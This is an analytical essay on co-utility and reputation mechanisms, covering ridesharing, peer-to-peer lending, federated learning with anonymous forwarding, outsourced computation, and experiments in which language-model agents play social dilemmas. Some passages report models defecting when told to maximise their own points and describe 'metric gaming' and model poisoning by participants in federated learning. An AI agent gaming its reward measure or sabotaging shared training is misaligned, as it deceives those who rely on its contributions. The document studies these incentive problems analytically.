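Ridesharing shows why people may need reputation even for an exchange that benefits both sides. Suppose a driver and a passenger would each spend €12 travelling alone, and save €6 each by sharing a car. The passenger also thinks there is a probability q that the driver will be dangerous or fail to turn up, which would cost the passenger the equivalent of €54. Accepting pays on average only if

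6(1 − q) > 54q,

so q must be below 10%. A good record can persuade the passenger that it is. Here reputation provides information about drivers as well as a reason for them to behave well.

David Sánchez, Sergio Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer published a ridesharing system in 2016 that addresses both mistrust and privacy. Commercial services match drivers with passengers centrally, charge a commission and collect records of their movements. In the 2016 system, users' phones exchange offers and requests directly and anonymously, and reveal sensitive details only after both sides agree to a trip. Drivers and passengers rate each other, and each can check the other's reputation before agreeing. Other users' devices store these reputations in small pieces and compute them together.

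The researchers simulated the system using the recorded movements of taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area. They measured how widely people would adopt ridesharing and how much individuals and society would benefit. Recorded journeys can show how often routes and times match, but not whether strangers would trust the scores. Taxi trips may also differ from the regular journeys of people who drive their own cars.

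Co-car, a free Android app based on the system, could have tested it in practice. SINC's *Una aplicación de móvil permite compartir coche sin intermediarios* (2017) announced the app in March 2017, when a beta version was available. There appear to be no published figures for users or completed trips, and no record of a later version. The project that funded the app ended five months after the announcement. Even with honest scores, a ridesharing app needs many users in one area before anyone is likely to find a matching trip.

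The group also applied reputation to loans between individuals. In *Filtering P2P Loans Based on Co-Utile Reputation*, Turi, Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2016) simulated a lending market with a random sample of loans from LendingClub, an American lending platform. Borrowers with higher reputations were less likely to default, so the scores could help lenders avoid risky borrowers. Because the real borrowers had taken out their loans without this reputation system, the experiment tests how well the scores identify defaulters but provides little evidence on whether the fear of a bad score would make people repay.

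File distribution has a simpler incentive problem, since a peer with a file gains nothing by sending it to others. Kamvar and colleagues cite measurements of Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, where fewer than 7% of peers supplied over half the files and up to a quarter shared none. A network can reward sharing with faster downloads or better connections. The 2018 book on co-utility includes a chapter on distributing content while protecting privacy.

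In another chapter, Domingo-Ferrer applies co-utility to "digital oblivion", the deletion of information that its owner no longer wants others to keep. Reputation is harder to use here because others can't see a copy that someone has secretly kept. They can penalize that person only if the copy resurfaces and someone can trace it.

Reputation works on a large scale when a company runs the system. On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers rate each other and the company stores the results. Stokkink, Stannat and Pouwelse (2020) concluded in *Foundations of Peer-to-Peer Reputation* that only centrally governed systems of this kind had succeeded in classifying good and bad behaviour online.

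### Newcomers, surveillance and social credit

The defences against whitewashing also make it difficult for honest newcomers to get help. In Domingo-Ferrer and Manjón's protocol, peers ignore messages from anyone whose reputation is more than a small margin below their own. A newcomer can therefore get help only from peers with low reputations, who may be unreliable. A wider margin would help newcomers, but peers with high reputations have little to gain from accepting it. Someone who loses a good reputation through an error has the same difficulty as a newcomer.

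Reputation also conflicts with the privacy that many of these protocols are meant to protect. A record of past conduct is useful only if others can link it to the person they are dealing with now. Even under a pseudonym, an unusually precise score could reveal that two messages came from the same peer. The Barcelona business school ESADE compares online reputation to a public letter of introduction that people cannot control and that affects their future opportunities.

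Domingo-Ferrer responded to the problem of surveillance in 2018, after China had announced a national reputation system called social credit. He argued that a general reputation system must be decentralised and preserve privacy to avoid harming citizens, and proposed a peer-to-peer protocol in which both those who give scores and those who receive them stay anonymous. He also argued that following the protocol honestly is each agent's rational choice.

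Under such a system, no government or company would have a central file on everyone's conduct. But the system would not help someone whom others exclude because of a low score, and an unfair score could be harder to challenge when the raters are anonymous. People would still have to decide which conduct deserves a good score.

That decision matters because a large enough penalty can make almost any behaviour co-utile. Suppose again that Bill and Rose already own the caps they prefer, so that keeping them is worth 2 to each and swapping only 1. Now suppose a reputation system subtracts 2.5 from the payoff of anyone who keeps their cap. Giving becomes the dominant strategy, and both end up with 1. If they could stay out without a penalty, they would keep their 2, and the swap would fail the requirement that taking part be better than staying out. But in a system that covers a whole society,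 staying out may also damage a person's reputation. If that penalty is also 2.5, staying out is worth −0.5, and the swap satisfies every definition of co-utility even though it leaves both with the cap they like less.

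## Co-utile machine learning and outsourced computation

A reputation system needs someone who can tell good conduct from bad, but common ways of protecting privacy in federated learning remove this ability. In each round of training, a manager averages the peers' updates, which are lists of changes to the model's parameters. An update can reveal something about the private data used to compute it, so peers have a reason to hide their updates from the manager.

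### The conflict between privacy and detection

Peers can hide their updates by adding random noise, as in differential privacy, but the noise makes the model less accurate. They can also use cryptography that reveals only the sum of everyone's updates. Suppose nine peers each change a parameter by +1, and a tenth changes it by −20 to ruin the model. A manager who sees only the total of −11 cannot tell which peer caused the damage or discard the −20, as they could if they saw all ten numbers.

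Hiding the updates also weakens reputation as an incentive. As in the cap game, a penalty works only if cheats are more likely than honest peers to get a bad mark. A manager who sees only the sums of updates has to treat all peers alike, so no penalty, however large, can deter cheating. More generally, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* that strong privacy protections restrict what anyone can audit and may make harmful manipulation harder to detect.

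Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues proposed a way around this in their 2021 paper on federated learning. The manager sees every update in full but does not know which peer produced it. The updates need no added noise, and the manager can check them one by one.

### How an update reaches the manager

The peer who computes an update (the generator) encrypts it so that only the manager can read it, then hands it to another peer. This forwarder, like each later one, passes the update to another peer with probability p and otherwise submits it to the manager. Peers refuse updates from anyone whose reputation is too far below their own. Forwarders know who handed them an update but cannot read it, while the manager can read it but knows only who submitted it.

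If the update is good, the generator and the first forwarder share a reward in reputation. If it is bad, the system traces it back along its path to the generator, who loses reputation.

Let E be the expected number of forwarders. There is always at least one, and with probability p that forwarder passes the message on, which starts the same process again. So

E = 1 + pE, which gives E = 1/(1 − p).

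An update has two forwarders on average when p = 1/2 and ten when p = 0.9. The peer who submits an update is also its first forwarder with probability 1 − p. A higher p therefore hides the generator better but requires more messages per update.

Domingo-Ferrer and Manjón use the same kind of channel in their protocol for joint computation and explain why the originator of a message should never submit it directly. If originators also submitted with probability 1 − p, the l-th forwarder would submit the message with probability pˡ(1 − p). The peer who submitted a message would then be more likely to be its originator than any given forwarder.

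### Why only the first forwarder earns a reward

Rewarding only the first forwarder of an update keeps the reward from shrinking as the path gets longer. If all forwarders shared one point of reputation equally, each would get more by submitting the update at once than by passing it on. Every update would then have a single forwarder, who would know that the previous peer was the generator. When only the first forwarder is rewarded, peers who cannot tell whether they are first still carry messages in the hope that they are. Their chance of being first is 1 − p on average, so with p = 1/2 the expected reward for carrying a message is half the full one.

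Peers therefore have a reason to accept messages, but not to forward them to other peers. Domingo-Ferrer and Manjón argue that forwarding a message takes about as much effort as submitting it, so it is rational to choose between the two with the prescribed probabilities. But an indifferent peer could just as well submit every message directly. If the next peer might lose or refuse the message, submitting is strictly better, because nobody earns a reward for a message that never arrives. Selfish forwarders would then shorten every path to one forwarder. The manager still would not know who generated an update, but could find out with the help of the peer who submitted it.

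The value of the reward is also uncertain. A peer with a high reputation can more easily find others to carry its updates, and so contribute anonymously. This matters to peers who want to contribute, but a free-rider who sends nothing has no updates to hide, so it loses little from a low score. To deter free-riding, the manager would have to withhold the model, or something else of value, from peers with low scores.

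Tracing creates its own privacy risk. If scores are public, a curious manager could report a good update as bad and watch whose score falls. The manager would give up one good update, a small loss if it wants to identify a particular person.

### The federated learning simulations

Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues simulated 100 peers over 500 rounds and gave each peer a fixed probability of behaving honestly. In a mixed population, the correlation between honesty and reputation was 0.977.

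Almost any running score would do well on this test. If peers' honesty were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a simple count of each peer's good updates over 500 rounds would correlate with honesty at about 0.998. The result still shows that random forwarding and shared rewards, which depend partly on luck, add little noise to the scores.

In another run, 10% of the peers sent mostly bad updates. About 4,000 of the 50,000 updates were bad, and the manager discarded 2,831 updates. Once the system had settled, about 80% of the discarded updates were bad. If that rate had held from the start, the manager would have removed about 2,265 bad updates and 566 good ones. About 1,735 bad updates, or 43% of the bad ones, would have remained, and the share of bad updates would have fallen from 8% to 3.7%.

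The ten bad peers produced 5,000 updates between them. If nearly all of the 4,000 bad updates came from them, about 80% of what they sent was bad. If a manager had discarded their updates at random, about 80% of the discards would therefore also have been bad. The figures are consistent with reputation identifying bad peers but not helping to separate their bad updates from their good ones.

The simulated peers did not choose strategies, so these runs test whether reputation tracks conduct, not whether selfish peers would comply. The case for compliance is an argument in prose about what each participant wants. A simulation could test it by letting peers try alternatives, such as skipping the training or submitting every message directly, and keep whichever benefited them most.

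The argument assumes that most peers want a good model and that the manager can recognise a bad update. Both assumptions are weaker when peers have different kinds of data. Suppose nine hospitals treat mostly young patients and a tenth treats mostly old ones. The tenth hospital's honest update may look like sabotage, and the hospital may lose reputation because its update reflects data that the others lack. Its updates may also be distinctive enough for the manager to link them across rounds. According to *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), participants typically have different data and mainly want a model that performs well on their own data, so they may not agree on what a good model is.

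A bad update can also look normal. A lazy peer could submit the average change from the previous round with a little added noise, without training anything. Kim and colleagues study this kind of problem as "metric gaming", in which participants improve the measure that earns them rewards instead of improving the model. They suggest mixing public tests with private ones and auditing the participants who have the most room to manipulate the results. They also derive two thresholds for penalties: participants still gain from harmful gaming if penalties are below the lower one, and penalties above the higher one start to discourage useful cooperation.

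### Peers who do not respond to incentives

Some peers attack even when doing so lowers their reputation. Domingo-Ferrer and Manjón assume that most peers are rational, including some who will attack if it benefits them. They assume that a minority are malicious and "irrational", meaning that they deviate from the protocol even when this leaves them worse off. But if utility expresses an agent's own preferences, a person whom a competitor pays to ruin a model is acting rationally, because this person values damage more than reputation. The protocol therefore depends on an assumption about what most peers want, as well as on their rationality.

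Penalties do not deter such a person, but they can limit the harm by making it harder for them to find forwarders. This works well against someone who always misbehaves, but a patient attacker can make up for bad updates with good ones, as in EigenTrust. If a bad mark lowers reputation four times as much as a good mark raises it, a fifth of the attacker's updates can be bad without any lasting loss.

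Simulated peers with a fixed probability of honesty cannot time their attacks, for example by waiting for a high score. *Dynamic behavior assessment protocol for secure Decentralized Federated Learning* addresses participants who change their behaviour for personal gain. It criticises existing decentralised systems for assuming that everyone is honest, which lets free-riders and malicious participants escape detection. In its design, participants judge each other by the quality of their updates, and a reputation protocol is meant to detect and remove those who change their behaviour in this way.

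*Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* describes the further problem of attackers who coordinate. Without a central coordinator, each peer must judge its neighbours from local information, and bad updates may travel through several peers before anyone notices them. The paper's proposed defence combines reputation with a search for suspicious coalitions. The co-utile framework avoids part of this problem because one manager sees all the updates, but that manager is the kind of central point that co-utility researchers wanted to avoid.

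### Outsourcing a joint computation

Domingo-Ferrer and Manjón apply the same approach to multi-party computation. Most general-purpose tools translate a program into a circuit of elementary operations and then compute on encrypted or divided data. The translation takes skill, because programmers often have to set limits on loops by hand and can hardly use recursion. In the co-utile version, other peers run the ordinary program on the actual inputs, and the protocol hides only whose inputs they are.

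Suppose ten people want to know how they rank by wealth, without telling anyone what they own. They are the clients, and the protocol works as follows:

1. The clients agree on the computation. Each of them secretly chooses several workers, for example three, from the peers whose reputations are closest to their own.
2. Each client sends their input through the anonymous channel to every peer in the network, so that nobody can tell who the workers are. A random number attached to the input lets workers recognise duplicates.
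3. Each client sends their workers the program, together with a key for encrypting the result.
4. The workers wait for all ten inputs, run the program and return the result along the path by which the request came.
5. The client accepts the most frequent answer. Workers who gave it get a good mark, and the others get a bad one.
6. The client also rewards the first forwarder of each request and gets a signed receipt. A client who cannot show a receipt gets a bad mark from the accountability managers, the peers who keep the client's score.

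The network then updates everyone's public score. Clients send their inputs at the same time, so nobody can wait to see the others' inputs and then withhold their own.

The protocol requires at least four clients. With two, each would know that any input other than their own belonged to the other. With three, a worker who is also a client may receive an input from a second client. Since clients never submit their own inputs directly, the worker can conclude that the input belongs to the third. With four, it could belong to either of the two remaining clients.

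This is weaker privacy than multi-party computation normally offers, because every peer can read every input. Manjón and Domingo-Ferrer say that nobody should use the system if other participants must not see the inputs or results. An input can also identify its owner. If one of the ten people is a well-known billionaire, the peers can tell who owns the largest fortune on the list.

If a worker colludes with the first forwarder, they can link the result the worker computed to the client's pseudonym, which the forwarder learns by receiving the reward. Domingo-Ferrer and Manjón consider such collusion hardly rational, since the two are strangers behind pseudonyms and the worker cannot check what the forwarder reports. But one person may control both identities. If an attacker controls 10% of the peers and clients choose at random, the attacker has a 1% chance of being both first forwarder and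 worker for a given request. Ten clients with three workers each send 30 requests in total, so the attacker could link at least one result to a pseudonym in about one computation in four.

The protocol also makes some lies profitable, including one by the millionaire in Domingo-Ferrer and Manjón's example, who supposedly gains nothing by misstating her fortune. For a ranking, each client includes their own input in the program they send to their workers. The millionaire can put her true fortune in that program and send a false one to everybody else. Her workers then compute her true rank, while the other clients get results based on the false figure.

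Voting is another example in the paper, with votes as inputs and the tally as a public result. According to the paper, if every peer is a voter, the tally should be correct even without reputation, because everyone wants a correct one. But voters also want their own candidate to win. Workers accept any input with a new random number, and start counting when they have as many inputs as there are clients. Someone could therefore vote twice using two different numbers, and the workers might then leave out the slowest voter. The printed protocol has no check against this, and would need a way to give each voter a single anonymous vote.

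### Costs and results of outsourcing

Domingo-Ferrer and Manjón measured how often clients got correct results, but not running time or network traffic. The traffic and computation can be roughly estimated from the protocol. In a network of 100 peers with ten clients, three workers per client and p = 1/2, each message passes through two forwarders on average and so takes three transmissions. The ten clients send 1,000 copies of their inputs, which takes 3,000 transmissions. The 30 requests and 30 results take another 180, and the workers run 30 computations. A trusted central computer could do the same job with ten inputs, one computation and ten results.

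Updating the scores can require much more communication. Suppose there are 100 peers, each with three accountability managers. In the score calculation as printed, each manager of each peer sends a number to all three managers of every peer. This takes 300 × 300 = 90,000 messages per round, and the rounds repeat until the scores settle. Managers could avoid most of these messages by ignoring pairs of peers who have never dealt with each other. Clients could also share workers, but they would then have to run the same program and trust workers whom others had chosen. Manjón and Domingo-Ferrer listed reducing communication as future work.

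The main simulation ran this network of 100 peers for 250 rounds, with each peer starting at a reputation of 0.01. In each round, ten random clients ranked their numbers. Malicious workers always returned random answers. With 20% malicious peers, honest peers ended with reputations between 0.010 and 0.012, and malicious peers between 0.006 and 0.008. Clients with high reputations got correct results nearly every time, while those with low reputations did so less than half the time on average. In the last 100 rounds, the rates were 100% for clients with high reputations and less than 20% for those with low reputations.

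Part of this success comes from using three workers. If a client picks them at random when 20% of peers are malicious, at least two are honest about 90% of the time. Reputation therefore raises an honest client's success rate from roughly 90% to 100%. It hurts malicious clients far more than it helps honest ones. Domingo-Ferrer and Manjón intended this as an incentive to be honest, although the simulated malicious peers could not respond by becoming honest.

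Random wrong answers are also easy to detect, since they seldom agree. But workers can earn rewards without computing anything if they all give the same wrong answer, such as "first place". The managers who compute scores can do the same.

The results depend on how far a sender's reputation can be below a receiver's before the receiver refuses the message. The simulation allowed a gap of 0.002, which was just small enough to separate the two groups, because a malicious peer with a reputation of 0.007 could not reach an honest one with 0.010. A newcomer with a reputation of zero could not have reached anyone, because even the malicious peers had at least 0.006.

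Manjón and Domingo-Ferrer later added a trial period for newcomers, a set number of rounds in which clients may choose them as workers whatever their reputation, but they cannot be clients themselves. They simulated 50 peers for 150 rounds, again with ten clients and three workers per client, and introduced one honest and one malicious newcomer in round 50. The trial period lasted 25 rounds, in which each newcomer would have done about 15 computations if clients had chosen newcomers as often as other peers. Manjón and Domingo-Ferrer argue that clients should choose newcomers because more honest peers make the network more robust. But all clients share this benefit, while the client that hires the newcomer risks a wrong answer, so a selfish client would leave the hiring to others.

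### Free-riding and incentives since 2025

Researchers still treat free-riding as a central problem in federated learning. The overview *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) divides the task in two: attracting and keeping participants, and evaluating what each contributes. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* analyses a game in which participants decide how much data to label for a shared model. Left to themselves, some free-ride and others spend too much, and the total cost can be far higher than under full cooperation. The paper proposes to correct this with rules for contributions and for transfers between participants.

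*Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) proposes one of several recent schemes that change what participants receive. The organiser of the training moves first and rewards participants according to a score for their own contribution, because rewards that depend only on the shared model's accuracy encourage free-riding. The paper concludes that free-riding cannot be an equilibrium under this scheme, although everyone may decline to take part if the effort is too burdensome.

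In *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism that lets people obtain a model either by helping to train it or by buying it. The buyers' payments fund rewards for those who help. This directly addresses a weakness of the co-utile framework, because anyone who does not contribute has to pay for the model. On a hardware prototype, the mechanism raised social welfare by up to 352% over existing mechanisms and cut extra incentive costs by 93%.

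*Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025) addresses the conflict between privacy and accuracy. Participants add noise to their own updates, and the scheme uses tokens instead of money to discourage them from adding too much. If everyone else adds the target amount of noise, a participant who deviates gives up more and gets no more value from the model, so the target is a Nash equilibrium. The co-utile framework adds no noise, but it needs peers willing to forward each other's messages.

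Other schemes deal with how much each participant contributes. In *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026), participants adjust their level of participation after each round, and the server weights their updates in proportion. For example, levels of 60, 30 and 10 would give weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Participants report their own levels, so the server would need a way to check these reports if a participant could gain influence by exaggerating.

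*DisC* (November 2026) covers over-the-air federated learning, in which devices transmit simultaneously and their radio signals add up on the way to a base station. The base station selects the devices with the highest participation levels in equilibrium. The paper proves that at least one Nash equilibrium exists, but this does not guarantee that selfish devices will reach it. The manager in the co-utile framework inspects updates one by one, but the base station cannot, because the signals combine before they arrive.

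It may be possible to evaluate participants without seeing their individual updates. *Inferring contributions in privacy preserving federated learning*, published in ERCIM News, describes a fully distributed method for estimating contributions that does not need a common dataset representing all the participants. If such estimates are accurate enough, careless peers can get more bad marks than honest ones even when cryptography hides the updates, and reputation can work without anonymous forwarding.

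*CYCle* (Tastan et al., 2025) presents a protocol for choosing collaborators in decentralised learning, which uses no central server. In the paper's experiments, all participants gained from collaborating, even when their data differed greatly. This resembles the co-utility requirement that everyone do better by taking part. The experiments measured these gains, whereas the co-utile simulations measured discarded updates and reputations.

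The Tarragona group has moved in the same direction. The dblp bibliography of Jesús A. Manjón lists a 2023 paper by Manjón, Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia on "fully decentralized learning via co-utility". Removing the manager would eliminate a central point of failure and someone who might try to identify contributors. But the peers would then have to judge the updates themselves, and each would need a reason to do so honestly.

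## Whether AI agents cooperate when cooperation pays

The Tarragona group's simulated peers could not choose their own strategies. Experiments with large language models come closer to testing whether agents that do choose would follow a co-utile protocol, because a language model can read the rules of an unfamiliar game, reason about them and choose a move. Companies also increasingly use such models as agents that negotiate, trade or write software for people. Most researchers who run these experiments do not use the word co-utility, but they test its central premise, that suitable rules make capable, self-interested agents cooperate.

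### The CoopEval experiment

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of rules using the same games and the same six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

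The models played four social dilemmas, games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off than cooperation would:

- A prisoner's dilemma with exactly the payoffs of the cap game.
- A short version of the traveller's dilemma, with claims from $2 to $5.
- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate. If the second player keeps everything, that player gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. If neither cooperates, each gets 4.
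- A public goods game for three players, in which contributing costs a player 1 and gives each of the three 0.5.

When the models played each game once with no added rules, the recent ones almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about one time in five. Earlier studies had found that models trained to reason cooperate less, but Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models without such training defected too.

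They then added one of four mechanisms to each game. With repetition, the same players meet again. With reputation, players change partners every round and see records of past conduct. Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party, and contracts let them agree on payments that depend on each player's actions. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

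| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation: partner's own record | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation: also earlier partners' records | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earn more points become more common over 1,000 steps, as they might if users switched to the agents that served them best. Without a mechanism, selection removes GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperates. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removes the models that cooperate badly, leaving almost full cooperation. Only the mix of models changes in this calculation, because the models themselves do not learn. The method does not work for reputation, so the experiment does not show whether selection would improve the mechanism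 co-utility researchers rely on most.

### How the mechanisms make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in theory. If every player strictly prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium, each mechanism can support that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player gains by deviating at any stage, so it does not depend on empty threats. Repetition and reputation need a high enough probability of further rounds, and the proof for reputation also requires the longer records that include earlier partners. With the shorter records, the result holds only for ordinary Nash equilibrium.

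The theorem can cover two of the three conditions for co-utility. Under the theorem, the better outcome is self-enforcing, and it also beats staying out if agents who stay out fall back on the old equilibrium. The third condition, Pareto optimality, depends on which outcome the players aim for. Full cooperation is Pareto-optimal in all four dilemmas, so a protocol that reaches it can meet all three conditions.

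In the experiment, each round had a 0.8 probability of being followed by another, so players could always expect four more on average. Conditional giving in the cap game needs a probability of only one half that another round will follow, so it meets the three conditions under repetition. It also meets them under reputation if new partners punish cheats in the same way and do not mistake the punishment for cheating.

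A mediator can make cooperation pay in a single round. Suppose it publishes this plan: if both people delegate, it gives both caps away, and if only one does, it keeps that person's cap. The payoffs, Bill's first, become:

| | Rose delegates | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bill delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Bill gives** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

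Delegating is never worse for Bill than either alternative, and it is strictly better if Rose delegates. The rule "both delegate" meets the three conditions but fails both 2015 definitions, because Bill would get 3 if Rose gave her cap away unconditionally.

With a contract, Bill and Rose could agree that anyone who keeps a cap after receiving one pays the other person 1.5. If only one of them gives, each ends up with 1.5. Giving is now strictly better whatever the other does, since it yields 2 instead of 1.5 if the other gives and 1.5 instead of 1 if the other doesn't. While the contract is in force, 2 is the most either can get, so the swap is strictly co-utile. The cheat loses 1.5, as with the reputation penalty, but here the victim receives it.

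The two mechanisms with the highest scores both need an outside party, either to enforce the contract or to carry out the mediator's plan. In the experiment, the researchers' software did both without fail. The three-condition definition allows such help, but co-utility began with the problem of agents who have no common enforcer. For such agents, the relevant scores are 0.587 for repetition and 0.321 or 0.227 for reputation.

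### Why mechanisms with similar guarantees performed differently

The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. An agent's best choice may therefore depend on what it expects the others to do.

Suppose Bill thinks that Rose will give until he cheats with probability p, and will otherwise always keep her cap. Over the five rounds he can expect, giving on the same condition earns him 10 against a conditional giver and 4 against someone who always keeps. If he always keeps, he earns 7 and 5. Conditional giving is better when

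10p + 4(1 − p) > 7p + 5(1 − p),

so p must be above one quarter. The contract requires no such confidence, because giving is better in every case. Many of the contracts that the models wrote had this property. They made cooperation at least weakly dominant 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma.

The need for confidence does not by itself explain why reputation did so much worse than repetition, because the threshold is still one quarter with changing partners if everyone can see who has cheated and who has only punished a cheat. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the difference lies in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to decide well. A contract states the new incentives outright, while reputation requires an agent to interpret a history, predict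 what a stranger will do and guess how future strangers will judge its response.

The models' behaviour fits this explanation. Doubt about other players' intentions appeared in 58% of their written reasoning under the reputation mechanism, far more than under the other mechanisms. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, as the theory requires. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, which removes much of the reason to earn a good record.

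The score was lower with longer records, even though they should help agents tell punishment from cheating. The difference is small compared with the reported margins of about 0.1, so it may be due to chance. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when future rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Mediation and contracts also had the advantage that one good proposal could make up for several bad ones, because every player proposed a mediator or contract and the group chose one by approval voting. The models did not always write good proposals, though. In the trust game, a single clause is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium: if the first player invests and the second keeps everything, the second pays the first 11. The second player then gets 9 by keeping everything and 10 by sharing. Claude's contracts made cooperation an equilibrium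 83% of the time, and the other models' contracts did so between 50% and 67% of the time.

The agents also gained unevenly under contracts. The Gemini version without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The definition of co-utility permits such inequality as long as everyone gains.

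These rankings apply to particular versions of each mechanism. Tewolde points out that the agents under reputation had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting the records, while the agents under mediation and contracts could vote. Each combination of models, game and mechanism ran only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result of any single match-up.

### Reputation among agents that choose their partners

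Reputation worked much better in an experiment in which agents could avoid bad partners. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called RepuNet and tests it on groups of 20 agents, all running the small model GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent describes its partner's reputation in words and scores it from −1 to 1. It also assesses its own reputation and decides whether to gossip about its partner and whether to keep a link to that partner for future rounds.

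The agents faced a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary programme to save energy, and an investment game in which a trustee could break an agreement about sharing the proceeds. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
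| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Cooperation fell below 20% only when Ren and colleagues removed both reputation and gossip, though they write that it fell this low without reputation. Gossip added little once agents had reputations. About 90% of it was positive, so it did little to warn agents about cheats.

Several differences from CoopEval could account for the better result. In RepuNet, agents with good reputations formed clusters and cut their links to defectors, so a defector could lose all its cooperative partners, whereas CoopEval assigned partners at random. Ren and colleagues also gave some agents prosocial preferences. The system repeatedly asked agents to reflect on how others saw them, which may have encouraged good behaviour directly. The experiment removed an agent's view of itself and its view of others together, so it cannot separate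 these effects. It is good evidence that a reputation system can sustain cooperation among language models, but weaker evidence that purely selfish models would maintain it.

### Rewards for contributing to a shared answer

Language models can also free-ride when they work on one task together. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, treat such teamwork as a sequential public goods game, in which models take turns and each sees some or all of the earlier work. The last model's answer counts as the team's answer. Model i receives the reward

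Rᵢ = −ℓᵢ + (ρ/n)C − P·1(C < B) + γ(cᵢ/B)C.

Here ℓᵢ is the cost of the model's work, cᵢ is the score of its own contribution and C is the score of the final answer. Each of the n models gets a share ρ/n of the final score, and each loses P if the final score is below the threshold B. The factor 1(C < B) equals 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The last term is a bonus that rises with both the model's own score and the team's.

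Liang and colleagues prove that if ρ, γ and P are large enough, the game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every model contributes a positive amount and the task succeeds. But they assume that a model always produces something with a positive score, so every model contributes a positive amount whatever it chooses.

They also require ρ/n to be larger than the cost of improving a contribution by one point. A model whose one-point improvement raises the final score by one point then gains from its share even without a bonus. The last model in the sequence is always in this position, because its score is the team's score. In CoopEval's public goods game, by contrast, a contribution costs 1 and returns only 0.5 to the contributor, so a player does better by free-riding. The theorem therefore covers an easier problem than the usual public goods dilemma.

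In the experiments, three small models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters worked in sequence. In one arrangement, they solved 93% of a set of school mathematics problems with the mechanism and 79% without it. On a test of general knowledge, they scored 78% with it and 72% without it. The best single model, given a few worked examples, solved 92% of the mathematics problems, so the mechanism mostly brought the team up to the level of its strongest member. The order of the models also mattered a lot. When each model saw only the previous contribution, the team solved 95% of the problems in one order with the strongest model last, and 66% in another with the smallest last.

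Liang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the system on this reward. Their experiment therefore shows that a designer who controls a whole team can train it to work together, but it does not test whether independent agents would choose to cooperate. Co-utility concerns agents with different owners, and in that case someone would have to provide the bonus and score every contribution fairly.

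### Agents that can read each other's code

Software agents, unlike people, can show each other exactly how they make decisions. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, although others had studied the idea before.

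The simplest cooperative program, like the representatives with matching instructions described earlier, gives its cap away only to an exact copy of itself. This is fragile because one extra space in Bill's program makes both programs keep their caps.

A more flexible program gives if it can prove that the other program will give to it. Suppose Bill and Rose both submit programs of this kind, and let S be the statement that both programs give. If S had a proof, each program would find it and give, so S would be true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The two programs therefore find the proof and cooperate, even if their code differs in detail. If Bill submits a program that keeps his cap, Rose's program finds no proof that Bill's will give, so it keeps her cap.

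Simulation can replace proof. Let Rose's program give with a small probability ε, and otherwise run Bill's program to see how it would treat hers and copy the result. The random element is necessary because two programs that always simulated each other would never stop. If Bill's program gives with probability g, Rose's gives with probability ε + (1 − ε)g, and Bill's expected payoff is

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)g.

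If ε is below one half, this rises with g, so Bill does best by always giving and gets 2. Mutual giving then meets the three conditions of co-utility in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, without reputation or payments.

Programs can also support many other outcomes. Any feasible payoffs will work if each player gets more than the other could hold them to, which in the cap game means more than 1 each. Suppose Bill's program always gives his cap and Rose's keeps hers 40% of the time, and each switches to keeping if the other's program departs from this arrangement. Bill then gets 1.2 on average and Rose gets 2.4. This arrangement also meets the three conditions, so Bill and Rose would still have to agree on which programs to write.

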